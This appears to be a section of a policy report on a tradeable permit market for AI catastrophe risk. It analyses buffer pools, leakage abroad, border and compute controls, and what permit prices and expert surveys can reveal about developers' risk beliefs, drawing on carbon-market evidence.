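Since the 2010s, California's forest programme has tested a common buffer on a large scale. Landowners earn credits for storing extra carbon in trees, and companies in the state's carbon market can surrender a limited number of them in place of permits. The state requires the carbon to stay stored for 100 years. Because fire and disease can release it sooner, each project puts some of its credits into a shared pool, and CARB cancels one pooled credit for every ton of carbon lost.

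*California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized* reports that each project contributes 2 to 4 percent of its credits to the pool for fire, 3 percent for disease and insects, 3 percent for other natural disasters and 1 to 9 percent for problems such as bankruptcy. By January 2022, projects had contributed 31 million credits, about 6 million of them for fire. The study estimated that in less than ten years, fires had destroyed carbon worth 5.7 to 6.8 million credits, at least 95 percent of the share meant to cover a century of fires. Sudden oak death, a single tree disease, could destroy carbon worth 82 to 159 percent of the credits set aside for disease and insects.

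The study found no published analysis justifying the rates. Forests in upstate New York had the same fire ratings as forests in the dry West, and the ratings did not account for a warming climate. The rules have not had a scientific update in the decade since, according to Mason (2026).

Fires continued to use up the pool's credits. CarbonPlan (2023), a research group whose staff worked on the study, calculated from state records that fires had used nearly a third of all credits ever contributed by late 2023. *Increasingly active wildfire seasons threaten the sustainability of forest-backed carbon offset programs* (Badgley, 2024) reports that a record number of participating forests burned in 2024. In July 2026, a fire burned more than half of a project in Oregon. CarbonPlan (2026) expected it to remove more than 500,000 credits from the pool, or about 2 percent of the balance, which implies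 a balance of roughly 25 million.

People disagree about whether such a pool is sound. The Climate Trust's *California ARB buffer mitigates current wildfire risk to forest carbon projects* called contributions more than adequate so far, while Badgley and Cullenward (2022), in *California forest carbon buffer pool update*, called the pool "effectively insolvent". Both can be right, because any pooled credit can cover any loss, so the pool can cover today's fire losses with credits meant for bankruptcies or diseases decades from now. New projects add credits but also increase the amount of forest that can burn.

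A forest project has up to 23 months to measure and report a carbon loss. Five years after the 2020 Lionshead fire, no one had published how much carbon one project had lost (CarbonPlan, 2025). Another fire damaged the Klamath East project so badly in 2021 that CARB terminated the project and cancelled 1.14 million pooled credits. Little more than a month after CARB approved the termination, the owner listed 87 percent of the same land as four new projects (CarbonPlan, 2024). An AI developer could similarly withdraw a model and apply for a new estimate for a slightly altered copy. The copy should keep the old estimate until evaluators have evidence that it is safer.

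A buffer would work less well for catastrophe risk than for carbon. Cancelling a pooled forest credit can make up for a burnt ton because the credit represents a ton of carbon stored somewhere else. A permit saved from last year represents risk that nobody took last year, so cancelling it does not make C's model any safer today. In the hard case, even a pool that collected 30 permits a year from each model would need 99 years of contributions from one model, or one year of contributions from 99 models, to cover a rise of 2,970. The regulator's accounts might then balance while the model still ran at thirty times the ceiling.

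A small buffer could still cover modest revisions if the regulator filled it with the current year's permits. Developers with poorly tested models should contribute more permits, and a developer whose estimate rises should cover part of the increase itself. Otherwise it could leave most of the loss to other developers, as a forest owner in a fire-prone area could leave it to other owners.

### Why a fixed limit can make knowledge expensive

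All the rules except the freeze are meant to keep the official total at or below 100 after every discovery. *Climate targets under uncertainty* (Schmidt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2011) examined climate targets such as a maximum chance of exceeding two degrees of warming, and showed that fixed limits on a probability can work badly when people expect to learn more.

In one example, the climate is equally likely to have low, medium or high sensitivity to greenhouse gases, and a government accepts up to a 50 percent chance of missing its temperature target. If it has to act without knowing the sensitivity, it can choose a moderate policy, which has a one in three chance of failing because it fails only if sensitivity is high. If it learns the sensitivity first, it needs a lax policy for low sensitivity, a moderate one for medium and a strict one for high. If costs rise steeply enough as policy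 gets stricter, moving from the moderate policy to the strict one adds more cost than moving to the lax one saves. The government then pays more on average if it learns the sensitivity before acting, so under its own rule it would prefer not to know.

The same thing can happen with the four developers. Suppose their uncontrolled risk is equally likely to be 150 or 250 millionths. If the regulator works with the average of 200, the developers cut 100 and spend $2 billion. If it learns the true figure first, they must cut either 50, for $500 million, or 150, for $4.5 billion, which averages $2.5 billion. Learning the true figure adds $500 million to the expected cost, but the remaining risk averages 100 millionths either way, so the developers would prefer the regulator to put off the research.

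Schmidt and colleagues also considered applying the limit only to the average across everything a government might learn. This solves the problem, but a government that discovered high sensitivity could then do nothing, arguing that it would have met its target if sensitivity had been lower. Freezing C's estimate has the same fault, since the model could keep running at a risk of 3,010 because its average was once 40.

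One proposal is to put a price on risk and choose the policy with the lowest combined cost of risk and risk reduction. At $40 million per millionth of catastrophe probability, the developers would cut 100 millionths whichever risk estimate was correct, so learning the correct one would not raise their costs. But a fixed price would remove the firm ceiling on risk, and 150 millionths would remain if the higher estimate was correct.

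A legislature that wants a firm ceiling on risk has to accept that an upward revision will sometimes be very expensive. Besides protecting the assessors' budget, it should decide in advance how to respond to such revisions. *Moving targets*, a study of climate policy with an uncertain danger threshold, found that later regulators tend to relax existing plans even when they have learned nothing new.

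Sometimes no response can bring total risk under the ceiling. If a published model turned out to carry 3,010 millionths a year, stopping every other model would remove only about 3 percent of the total. Under the formula for setting the ceiling, the regulator could not issue any permits, even though the systems it shut down would be no more dangerous than before. It would make more sense to keep the ceiling of 100 millionths for systems that someone can still switch off, report the unrecoverable risk separately, and spend public money on defences against the published model.

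## Development that moves outside the market

The formula for the ceiling sets aside a share for risk from outside the market, and the market itself could make that share grow. If permits make AI development expensive in one country, some of it may move to countries that don't require them. The resulting increase in risk outside the market is called leakage. The leakage rate is that increase divided by the reduction in risk inside the market.

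### How risk gets out

A developer can train a model in a foreign data centre, or run it there for internal use, without moving its staff or customers. Customers can switch to foreign models if permits delay domestic ones or make them more expensive. Foreign rivals can speed up because they gain revenue from those customers or because weaker demand from the capped developers makes chips cheaper. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) describes the same price effect for carbon, where a cap lowers the price of fuel and other countries burn more of it.

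A developer that would have to buy permits for all the future risk of a published model could also publish the model's weights from a country that charges nothing, and anyone could then run a copy. Leakage can also be negative, meaning that the cap reduces risk outside the market, if it leads developers to invent better safeguards and foreign companies adopt them.

In the four-developer example, the developers cut 100 permits' worth of risk. Suppose that 25 of those 100 come from activity that moves abroad and runs there at four times the risk, because nobody checks its safeguards. It then imposes 100 millionths. The systems at home impose another 100, so the world total is back to 200 and the market has achieved nothing. A regulator that counted only relocated activity would put leakage at 25 percent, when the true rate is 100 percent. In general,

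leakage rate = share of cuts that moved abroad × (risk abroad ÷ risk at home).

The table shows the world total in millionths a year for other combinations.

| Share of cuts that moved | Half the risk abroad | Same risk | Four times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 102.5 | 105 | 120 | 150 |
| 10% | 105 | 110 | 140 | 200 |
| 25% | 112.5 | 125 | 200 | 350 |
| 50% | 125 | 150 | 300 | 600 |

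When a smelter moves abroad, its former neighbors at least breathe cleaner air, but moving development abroad does not protect the country it leaves from a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity or more. The development that moves is also likely to be the dangerous kind, because permits cost the most for systems with high official estimates of catastrophe probability.

Moving abroad also limits the permit price. Suppose it costs $30 million to move one permit's worth of activity. No developer will then pay more than $30 million for a permit. At that price, A and B cut 30 each, C and D cut 7.5 each, and the remaining 25 move abroad. The developers spend $1.875 billion instead of $2 billion, but because the risk is four times as high abroad, the world total is 200 millionths instead of 100. The regulator sees only that developers surrendered 100 permits and that the price was lower than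 expected.

Tightening the ceiling would make this worse. The price would stay at $30 million, so each permit the regulator withdrew would send another permit's worth of activity abroad, adding 4 millionths of risk there for every 1 removed at home. A looser ceiling of 125 permits would be safer. The price would still be $30 million, but nobody would gain by leaving, and the world total would be 125 millionths. A country acting alone therefore needs to know how much leaving would cost developers before it chooses a ceiling.

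### Leakage from carbon markets

Across 25 studies that used models to forecast carbon leakage, Chen and colleagues found rates from −8 to 90 percent, with an average of 27 percent. Measurements in heavy industry have mostly been lower. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,122 multinationals from 2007 to 2014, 261 of which owned plants in Europe's carbon market. If the market had pushed emissions abroad, Europe's share of a company's emissions should have fallen faster among the regulated companies, but it didn't. The data rule out a leakage rate above 14 percent, and the regulated companies also cut emissions outside Europe.

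That study could not detect sales that European companies lost to foreign rivals, and carbon prices were low for much of the period. Two OECD working papers examine leakage through trade instead. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* covers 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries and reports a median leakage rate of about 3 percent but an average of 14 percent. Rates were much higher for basic metals and small open economies. *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade* estimates that trade offset about 13 percent of the emissions cuts that carbon prices produced at cement and steel plants.

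Electricity is a better comparison for AI than steel, because customers can buy it over a wire from another jurisdiction without noticing the difference. It has also leaked more than steel. California, which imports about a third of its electricity, makes importers surrender permits for the emissions of the power plant they name. But importers can comply by rearranging contracts. If a dam that used to supply Oregon sells to California instead, and a coal plant that used to supply California sells to Oregon, California's reported emissions fall although both plants run as before. Bushnell, Chen and Zaragoza-Watkins (2013), in *Downstream regulation of CO2 emissions in California's electricity sector*, call this reshuffling and compare it to a consumer boycott that fails because enough other customers are willing to buy the product.

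*Border Carbon Adjustments When Carbon Intensity Varies across Producers* (Fowlie, Petersen and Reguant, 2021) simulates the western American grid in 2019 with a carbon price of $17 a ton. Emissions were 19,460 tons an hour when every western plant paid the price and 27,890 tons when only California's plants did. Adding California's rule for importers made no visible difference. In that simulation, imports accounted for 39 percent of the state's electricity but only 5 percent of its reported emissions. Actual emissions in 2019 were 8 percent below the simulated figure, perhaps because the model left out some regulations and limits on the grid.

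Nobody has measured the leakage precisely. Lo Prete, Tyagi and Xu (2022), in *California’s cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the Western Interconnection*, compared western plants with similar ones elsewhere in the country before and after the market opened. Their simulation gave a leakage rate of 96 percent for 2013, but the data were compatible with anything from 41 to 218 percent. For 2016 the simulated rate was 83 percent and the range was 17 to 177 percent. The closure of a large nuclear plant and the rapid growth of solar power made the market's effect hard to isolate. Fowlie and Burtraw (2022), in *Leakage Chapter Outline (DRAFT)*, point out that California's gas plants cut back mainly in daylight, while coal plants in other states ran more in the evening, so coal power did not simply replace gas power.

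The California Air Resources Board replies that emissions across the western grid have fallen, whereas a rise could have been a sign of leakage. But it also credits cheaper gas and renewable power, which would have lowered emissions anyway. The board at first banned reshuffling and made companies attest, under penalty of perjury, that they had not done it. After a federal energy commissioner complained that the board had never defined the term, it suspended enforcement and later listed 13 practices that did not count as reshuffling.

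For RGGI, leakage was substantial but less harmful. *Beneficial Leakage* (Fell and Maniloff, 2015) estimated that a quarter of the apparent cuts had leaked. The published version, *Leakage in regional environmental policy* (2018), found that coal plants inside the market ran less while gas plants in surrounding regions ran more, and Lo Prete and colleagues put the implied leakage rate at about 50 percent. Total emissions still fell, because a gas plant emits much less carbon than a coal plant. In the table's terms, the activity moved somewhere with lower risk. An AI regulator could hope for the same only if foreign developers were more careful than its own.

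### Charging at the border

The European Union now charges importers for the carbon released in making certain goods abroad. S&P Global reports that the definitive phase of this Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism began on 1 January 2026, after a period in which importers only had to report. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers buy certificates whose price follows the EU's permit auctions (European Commission, *First CBAM certificate price is now available*, 2026). The first price was €75.36 a ton. According to ICAP, importers of 50 tons or more a year must first surrender certificates by 30 September 2027, so nobody yet knows how well the charge works. As the charge takes effect, the EU is reducing the free permits it gives European producers of the same goods.

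California still relies on such free permits to keep its factories from leaving. Fowlie and Burtraw valued them at roughly $1 billion for 2020 and argued that many went to industries with little foreign competition. These permits are a form of benchmarking, which would work badly for AI.

California has also tried to correct for leakage after it happens. In one part of the western electricity market, the board retires permits when imports turn out to have caused more emissions than importers paid for. Fowlie and Burtraw want the state to explore extending this to a larger market. An AI regulator could likewise issue fewer permits when risk outside the permit market rises. But if developers can leave at a fixed cost, as in the $30 million case, issuing fewer permits would only drive more of them out.

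### Where AI development could go

Customers and developers will leave only if they can find comparable models abroad. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Most models with downloadable weights are Chinese, and Astral Codex Ten expected these downloadable models to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos within six to twelve months if trends held.

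American developers' seven-month lead limits how much a national permit ceiling can slow them before foreign developers overtake them. A three-month delay would leave American models four months ahead. A one-year delay would put them five months behind, unless foreign developers also slowed down, which they might do to the extent that they learn by copying American models.

Moving the largest training runs is harder than switching models. In a 2025 count by Epoch AI, the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in known AI supercomputers and China had about 15 percent, though the count covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total. A developer that moved a run to China would have to compete for a much smaller supply. It could still rent capacity in a third country, so the American lead in data centres is only a partial barrier.

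American export controls also limit what foreign developers can buy, but in January 2026 the Trump administration adopted rules as part of a plan to sell some AI chips to China and withhold others. According to Astral Codex Ten, chipmakers must check who their customers are, how well those customers guard the chips, and who rents computing power from them. The customers must also promise not to disclose the weights of models trained on the chips without telling the American government. The rules create some of the records a permit market would need, but the sales would help Chinese developers catch up.

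The argument that a national ceiling mainly shifts risk is strongest for existing models, because anyone can copy weights in hours and running a copy takes far less computing power than training the original. Governments can more plausibly control frontier training, because a few factories make the chips and large companies buy most of them. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful training run spread across separate sites reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. A government would probably notice an attempt to train a frontier model on ordinary devices, since by the same account it would take 5 to 10 percent of all the world's phones and computers.

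### What each remedy closes

| Remedy | Relocated training | Customers switching | Rivals speeding up | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits required for market access | Closed for developers that need the market | Mostly closed | Open | Open |
| Duties on cloud and chip suppliers | Closed where suppliers must comply | Open | Slowed | Open |
| Mutual recognition | Closed between members | Closed between members | Open outside | Open |
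| Treaty cap | Closed between members | Closed between members | Closed between members | Open for models already published |

A country can require permits from anyone who sells AI to its residents, wherever the model was trained. The EU's AI Act already applies to foreign companies that put models on the European market. But if the rule covered only the models sold in that country, a foreign developer could comply without reducing the total risk from its models. Suppose a foreign developer, F, has a safer model rated at 2 millionths of catastrophe probability and a riskier one rated at 20 millionths. F could buy 2 permits, for $80 million, to sell the safer model in the regulated market, and sell the riskier one everywhere else.

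The regulator should therefore make F hold permits for its worldwide risk, which would cost $880 million for 22 permits. Since F's risk was part of the share set aside for outsiders, the regulator could issue 22 more permits to cover it. F would pay if it earned $2 billion a year in the market, but if it earned only $300 million, it would leave and continue elsewhere at the same risk. Making market access conditional on permits works best on companies that need the market, and an open-weight developer that gives its models away may not need it.

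F might also refuse inspection. California treated power from unnamed plants as if it came from a fairly clean gas plant, so importers of coal power gained by hiding its source. An AI regulator should instead base the charge for an undocumented foreign model on the upper bound of its risk.

Blocking a company that refuses to pay is feasible and would keep most American customers from switching to it. Astral Codex Ten argues that foreign companies block American users when Washington tells them to, and that only technically skilled people get around the blocks. Blocking would do little to prevent misuse, because an attacker is likely to have those skills and could also work from another country.

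Suppliers can act before a model exists. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that cloud companies keep records, verify what their customers do and act against violations. They think these companies can mostly tell whether a customer is training a large model, and how much computing it has used, from information they already have, without reading confidential data. If suppliers refused to start large training runs without permits, a developer could not escape the market by renting the same company's computers abroad. It could still rent from a foreign company, which is why Heim and colleagues consider international agreement essential.

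Chip controls reach further, because foreign cloud companies also need chips. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a global chip registry, checks on chips' location after sale, production limits, and hardware that blocks training runs above a set size. They concede that some of this hardware isn't ready, and that better algorithms keep lowering the computing power needed for a given capability. Chip controls therefore mainly delay rivals.

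If two countries each demanded permits for worldwide risk, C would pay twice for the same 40 millionths. Under mutual recognition, each would accept permits surrendered to the other, as California and Quebec do in their linked carbon markets. But if one country rated C's model at 40 millionths and the other at 20, C would register in the second and surrender half as many permits. To prevent this, each country should accept the other's permits but apply the higher of the two estimates, or both should use the same assessors.

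Recognition doesn't determine how much risk the countries may impose together. If ten countries each set a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, the total could reach 1 in 1,000. A treaty would have to set one total and divide it, as COSPAR did for Mars, and then watch for governments that underestimate the risk from their own developers. If a government lowered its official total by 20 millionths without making anything safer, it could sell 20 permits abroad for $800 million, and the world's risk would rise by 20 millionths.

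A treaty might not need many members. Chen and colleagues cite a model in which leakage through trade falls from 28 percent to 3 percent if China joins Europe's climate effort, and another study on the importance of including fuel exporters. For AI, the equivalent would be the United States, China and the countries that make advanced chips or chipmaking machines. Plan A, the deal proposed in *AI 2040*, starts with the United States and China. It would also stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Astral Codex Ten calls this a real loss of freedom, but suggests that few companies would give away a model that cost $10 billion to train.

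## What the permit price reveals about developers' beliefs

When developers could move abroad for $30 million per permit's worth of activity, the permit price stayed at that figure, and the regulator could learn nothing from it about how dangerous their systems were. Without that option, the price might be more informative, but most of the information would be about profit. Developers do know more about their own systems than evaluators do, and a bid commits their money. *Secondary Risk Markets*, a blog post about insuring rare disasters, favours putting a price on such risks partly because prices transmit information.

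### What goes into a bid

The most a developer will pay for one more permit is the profit from one more permit's worth of activity, minus the loss it expects to suffer itself if that activity causes the catastrophe. Let π be the profit and L the amount the developer would lose. Let k be the factor by which the developer, rather than the regulator, thinks the official estimate understates the true risk. Then

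highest bid = π − k × 10^-6 × L.

Suppose a developer stands to lose $2 trillion. If it thinks a permit covers a one-in-a-million chance, its expected loss is $2 million, so a bid of $40 million means it expects a profit of $42 million before subtracting that loss. If it thinks the risk is ten times higher, its expected loss is $20 million, and the same bid means it expects a profit of $60 million. The regulator sees $40 million in both cases. The last two rows of the table add a smaller company that can lose only $50 billion.

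| Profit per permit ($ million) | Believed risk per permit (millionths) | Developer's own loss ($ billion) | Expected loss ($ million) | Highest bid ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1 | 2,000 | 2 | 40 |
| 60 | 10 | 2,000 | 20 | 40 |
| 40.5 | 10 | 50 | 0.5 | 40 |
| 45 | 100 | 50 | 5 | 40 |

A regulator could try to estimate k by auditing the developer's accounts, but it would need to know the profit very precisely. If it estimated the profit in the first row at $42 million, give or take 10 percent, k could be as high as 3.1 or even below zero, which would make no sense. Accounts also record past profits, while a bid depends on what the developer expects to earn from the next permit, perhaps with a model it has not yet released.

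Changes in the price are just as hard to interpret. Suppose each of the four developers has $2 trillion at stake and comes to believe that the true risk is ten times the official one. Each lowers every bid by $18 million, so the 100 permits sell for $22 million each instead of $40 million. The price would fall by the same amount if safety research had made every cut in risk 45 percent cheaper. A regulator could therefore mistake developers' growing fear of a catastrophe for progress in safety research.

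### Why extinction barely affects the price

In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a legal scholar, points out that a developer would bear only a small part of the loss from destroying the world. At $10 million a life, extinction would cost $83,000 trillion, so a developer with $2 trillion at stake stands to lose only about 1/41,500 of that. Its managers may bid less because they would die too, but the regulator can't know how much less.

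Weil would make developers pay punitive damages for smaller harms correlated with the uninsurable ones. A developer that expected such damages would deduct more from its bids, so its fears would affect the price more. Trout objects that such harms may be hard to find, that courts would estimate the correlation inconsistently, and that companies might prefer to spend their money on lawyers. The larger deduction would also depend on what the developer expected juries to do.

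*Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* proposes that AI companies pay the public in advance for endangering it. A commenter argued that centrally planned payments are a poor way to discover the price of risk, and suggested building on an "apocalypse bet" but couldn't work out an exact mechanism. In such a bet, the pessimist receives money now and repays it with interest if the world survives. The pessimist is paid first because nobody could collect on an ordinary bet after extinction.

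Small probabilities of catastrophe hardly change the terms of a loan. If money earns 10 percent, someone who ignores the catastrophe will borrow $100 today and repay $110 in a year. Someone who sees a 1-in-10,000 chance that nobody will be left to collect the debt will agree to repay up to $110.01, and at 1 in 1,000, up to $110.11. A tenfold difference in belief therefore changes the repayment by ten cents, which a slight doubt about whether the borrower will pay could easily hide.

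### Why auctions favour optimists

Suppose four developers would each earn $50 million from one more permit and have $2 trillion to lose in a catastrophe, but estimate the true risk at 1, 2, 5 and 10 in a million. Their highest bids are $48 million, $46 million, $40 million and $30 million, so the permit goes to the developer with the lowest estimate. Even if the four are right on average, the winner probably underestimates the danger. A company with little to lose has the same advantage, whatever it believes about the risk. *Secondary Risk Markets* describes the temptation for such a company to think "we'll be bankrupt anyway".

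Because of the optimists' advantage, the price also doesn't move much when one developer becomes alarmed. If only C decides that the risk is ten times the official figure, it sells about four of its 40 permits to A, B and D, and the price falls from $40 million to $38.2 million. If C is right, the trade makes the world safer when the flaw is only in C's system, but when all four systems share it, the trade just moves the same danger to companies that don't know about it.

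*Secondary Risk Markets* tries to correct a similar bias in insurance. In its example, Alice wants to borrow a $1,000 camera. Bob puts the chance that she will break it at 5 percent, and Carol puts it at 9 percent. Alice buys cover from Bob for $51, and if he has underestimated the risk, Carol can't profit from his mistake. The post proposes requiring Bob to offer bets on the camera to other insurers too. Carol would take some of them, and the two might settle on a price of $70, which implies a 7 percent risk. Over time, bets like these would move money from bad forecasters to good ones.

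A commenter objected that the side bets wouldn't necessarily change what Alice paid, and that they gave Carol a small reason to break the camera. The post's author conceded that the method fails for extinction. The method is more promising for the lower of the two ceilings, which covers incidents such as billion-dollar cyberattacks, because both sides of a bet would survive to settle it. Insurers' bets would be a better guide to beliefs about those incidents than the permit price.

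### What futures prices could add

A futures contract fixes a price today for a permit delivered later. If developers can save permits freely, next year's futures price will be close to today's price plus interest, so it adds little information. If the regulator limits saving, the futures price reflects traders' expectations about next year's rules, demand and official estimates. These are also hard to separate. A price of $48 million for next year could reflect a firm expectation that the regulator will issue only 80 permits, or a 40 percent chance that more capable models will raise uncontrolled risk from 200 millionths to 250, which would push the price to $60 million.

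A futures price may even fall when traders expect higher risk estimates. If they expect the regulator to raise C's estimate by 20 millionths, as in the true-up example, the price for next year is $48 million. If they expect it to raise every estimate by a quarter, the price is $38.4 million. In the second case, developers would have to cut more activity, and cutting the amount that needs one permit today would cost $48 million. But a permit would cover only four fifths of that amount, so it would be worth four fifths as much.

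A contract that paid $1,000 for each millionth in C's official estimate at the end of the year would be easier to interpret. If it traded at $46,000, traders would expect an estimate of about 46 millionths. The payout wouldn't require a catastrophe, so someone who found a flaw could profit from it. The regulator would have to bar its evaluators from trading, since they set the estimate. C could also hide a bad test result and bet on a low estimate.

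Traders in both kinds of contract would forecast what the regulator will announce. They could react quickly to news, as carbon traders did in 2006 when governments published verified emissions. But they would have no reason to bet on a danger they expected evaluators would never find.

### What permit prices can reveal about costs

The best case for learning from permit prices comes from banking. *Monetary Policy as Financial Stability Regulation* (Stein, 2012) models banks that fund loans with short-term debt because it is cheap. In a crisis they must sell assets quickly to repay it, which lowers the prices other banks can get for their assets. A regulator wants to cap this debt, but the right cap depends on how good the banks' investment opportunities are, and only the banks know that. If they can trade permits to issue the debt, a high price shows that the opportunities are good, and the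 regulator can issue more permits.

An earlier version, *Monetary Policy as Financial-Stability Regulation* (2011), gives an example. The best cap is initially 55.2 units of debt, and a permit costs 0.0056. When investments become more productive, the price jumps to 0.0146. The regulator uses the jump to work out how much productivity has risen and raises the cap to 58.9, which brings the price down to 0.0054. Nobody has set up such a market, but Stein argues that central banks already do something similar where banks must hold reserves against short-term debt, because the reserves act as permits and the interest rate as their price.

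Stein's regulator can draw this conclusion because it knows everything else in the model, including the 2 percent chance of a crisis, and the banks accept that figure. If bankers had privately decided that a crisis was less likely, the permit price would also have risen, and the regulator would have responded to their complacency by allowing more debt. In an AI market, the chance of catastrophe is disputed.

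A regulator could instead ask firms what their cuts cost, but the firms would have reasons to lie. *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control* (Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, 1980) describes a solution that Kwerel published in 1977. Firms report their costs, and the regulator uses the reports to set both the number of permits and a subsidy for each permit a firm holds but doesn't use.

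The four developers pay the lowest price for permits when they report their costs honestly. Assume that they buy their permits and that the harm from one more permit rises with the number issued, reaching $40 million at 100. If they report honestly, the regulator issues 100 permits and offers a subsidy of $40 million. If they overstate their costs by a quarter, it issues 111 permits, but the subsidy rises to $44.4 million and nobody will sell a permit for less. If they understate their costs by a quarter, it issues only 86, and scarcity pushes the price to $45.7 million.

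Kwerel's result requires a perfectly competitive permit market, which in practice means many firms. It also requires that each firm's pollution be interchangeable with any other's, and that the cost and damage curves be convex, so that each further cut costs more than the last and each further unit of pollution does at least as much harm. Even then, honesty is a firm's best choice only if it expects the others to be honest. A market with four AI developers clearly isn't perfectly competitive, and the developers' risks are less interchangeable if their models share flaws or are dangerous in combination.

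Dasgupta and his co-authors propose a tax that makes honesty each firm's best choice, whatever other firms do. Each firm's tax equals the total damage plus the other firms' costs, apart from an amount the firm can't influence, so each firm tries to minimise the cost to society. The tax doesn't require convex curves, but it can leave the government with a surplus or a deficit.

Both schemes assume that the regulator already knows how much harm the pollution does. They also would not reveal what developers believe about that harm, because an honest developer would report the cost of a cut minus the catastrophe losses it expects to avoid. Kwerel's scheme is unnecessary if each permit allows the same expected harm, because the subsidy would equal that harm whatever developers reported. The regulator could set the permit price equal to that harm instead.

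### Asking about beliefs directly

Trout's indemnity scheme would survey experts and developers about the risk itself, for example how likely an AI trained with a given amount of compute is to cause a given disaster within a given time. Developers could report what their private research implies about the danger without disclosing the research. Any company that wanted to train a new frontier model would have to take part in the latest survey.

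The Bayesian Truth Serum rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted, so it can pay people without waiting to see who was right. It also pays them for accurately predicting how others will answer.

Witkowski and Parkes (2014) give a yes-or-no example in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*. Someone who privately favours "yes" expects 76 percent of the others to say yes. People who favour "no" expect only 34 percent, which pulls the average prediction down to 63 percent. The first person therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the average prediction. In a very large group, the honest answer has an expected score of 0.19 and the false one −0.24. With only three respondents, the false answer does better, with an expected score of 0.30 compared with −0.45 for the honest one.

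A survey of the four developers alone might therefore reward lying, which is one reason to include many independent experts. Witkowski and Parkes devised a version that works with as few as three people, but only for yes-or-no questions. A regulator could use it to ask whether C's risk exceeds 20 millionths, then 40, and so on.

The payments for honest answers would have to exceed what a developer could save on permits by understating its risk. If C's answers could lower its own risk estimate by ten millionths, C would save $400 million, which is more than most surveys could pay. Trout notes that if C's own answers don't count towards its fee, C gains by raising its competitors' fees, which could break up an agreement among developers to understate everyone's risk. But C's rivals would have the same incentive to exaggerate C's risk. Trout proposes fining developers that collude and rewarding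 whistleblowers, and he says the method needs more testing.

The serum also compares answers only with other answers. If every respondent overlooks the same danger, they can all answer honestly and be paid well, but the estimate will be too low. A survey is still a better source of beliefs than the permit price, because respondents are asked about risk separately from profit.

### Using the price without chasing it

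The regulator can still learn from the price what its ceiling costs. A price of $40 million means that the last cut in risk costs developers about that much, after they allow for their own expected losses. The full set of auction bids is more useful because, if developers bid honestly, it also shows what other ceilings would cost, such as the extra $420 million a year for a ceiling of 90.

Copying Stein's rule and loosening the ceiling on permits whenever the price rises would be dangerous. The price might rise because AI has become more profitable, but it might also rise because developers have stopped worrying, because new systems are harder to make safe, or because someone is buying permits to keep a rival out. If marginal costs doubled, loosening the ceiling to hold the price at $40 million would work like a price ceiling and put 150 permits on the market.

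Developers could also exploit such a rule. Suppose the regulator promises to issue 20 more permits a year once the price reaches $50 million. The four developers could push the price to that level by raising their bids for one year, which would cost them an extra $1 billion for 100 permits. With 120 permits in later years, they would spend $720 million a year less on cuts and $160 million a year less on permits. They would recover the $1 billion in little more than a year, without anyone having shown that AI had become safer or safety more expensive.

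If the price jumps, the regulator should therefore investigate the cause without changing the ceiling. Auditors could check whether profits had risen, and the regulator could repeat the survey to see whether beliefs had changed. An independent measure of k would also make the price more informative by letting the regulator estimate the profit behind each bid.
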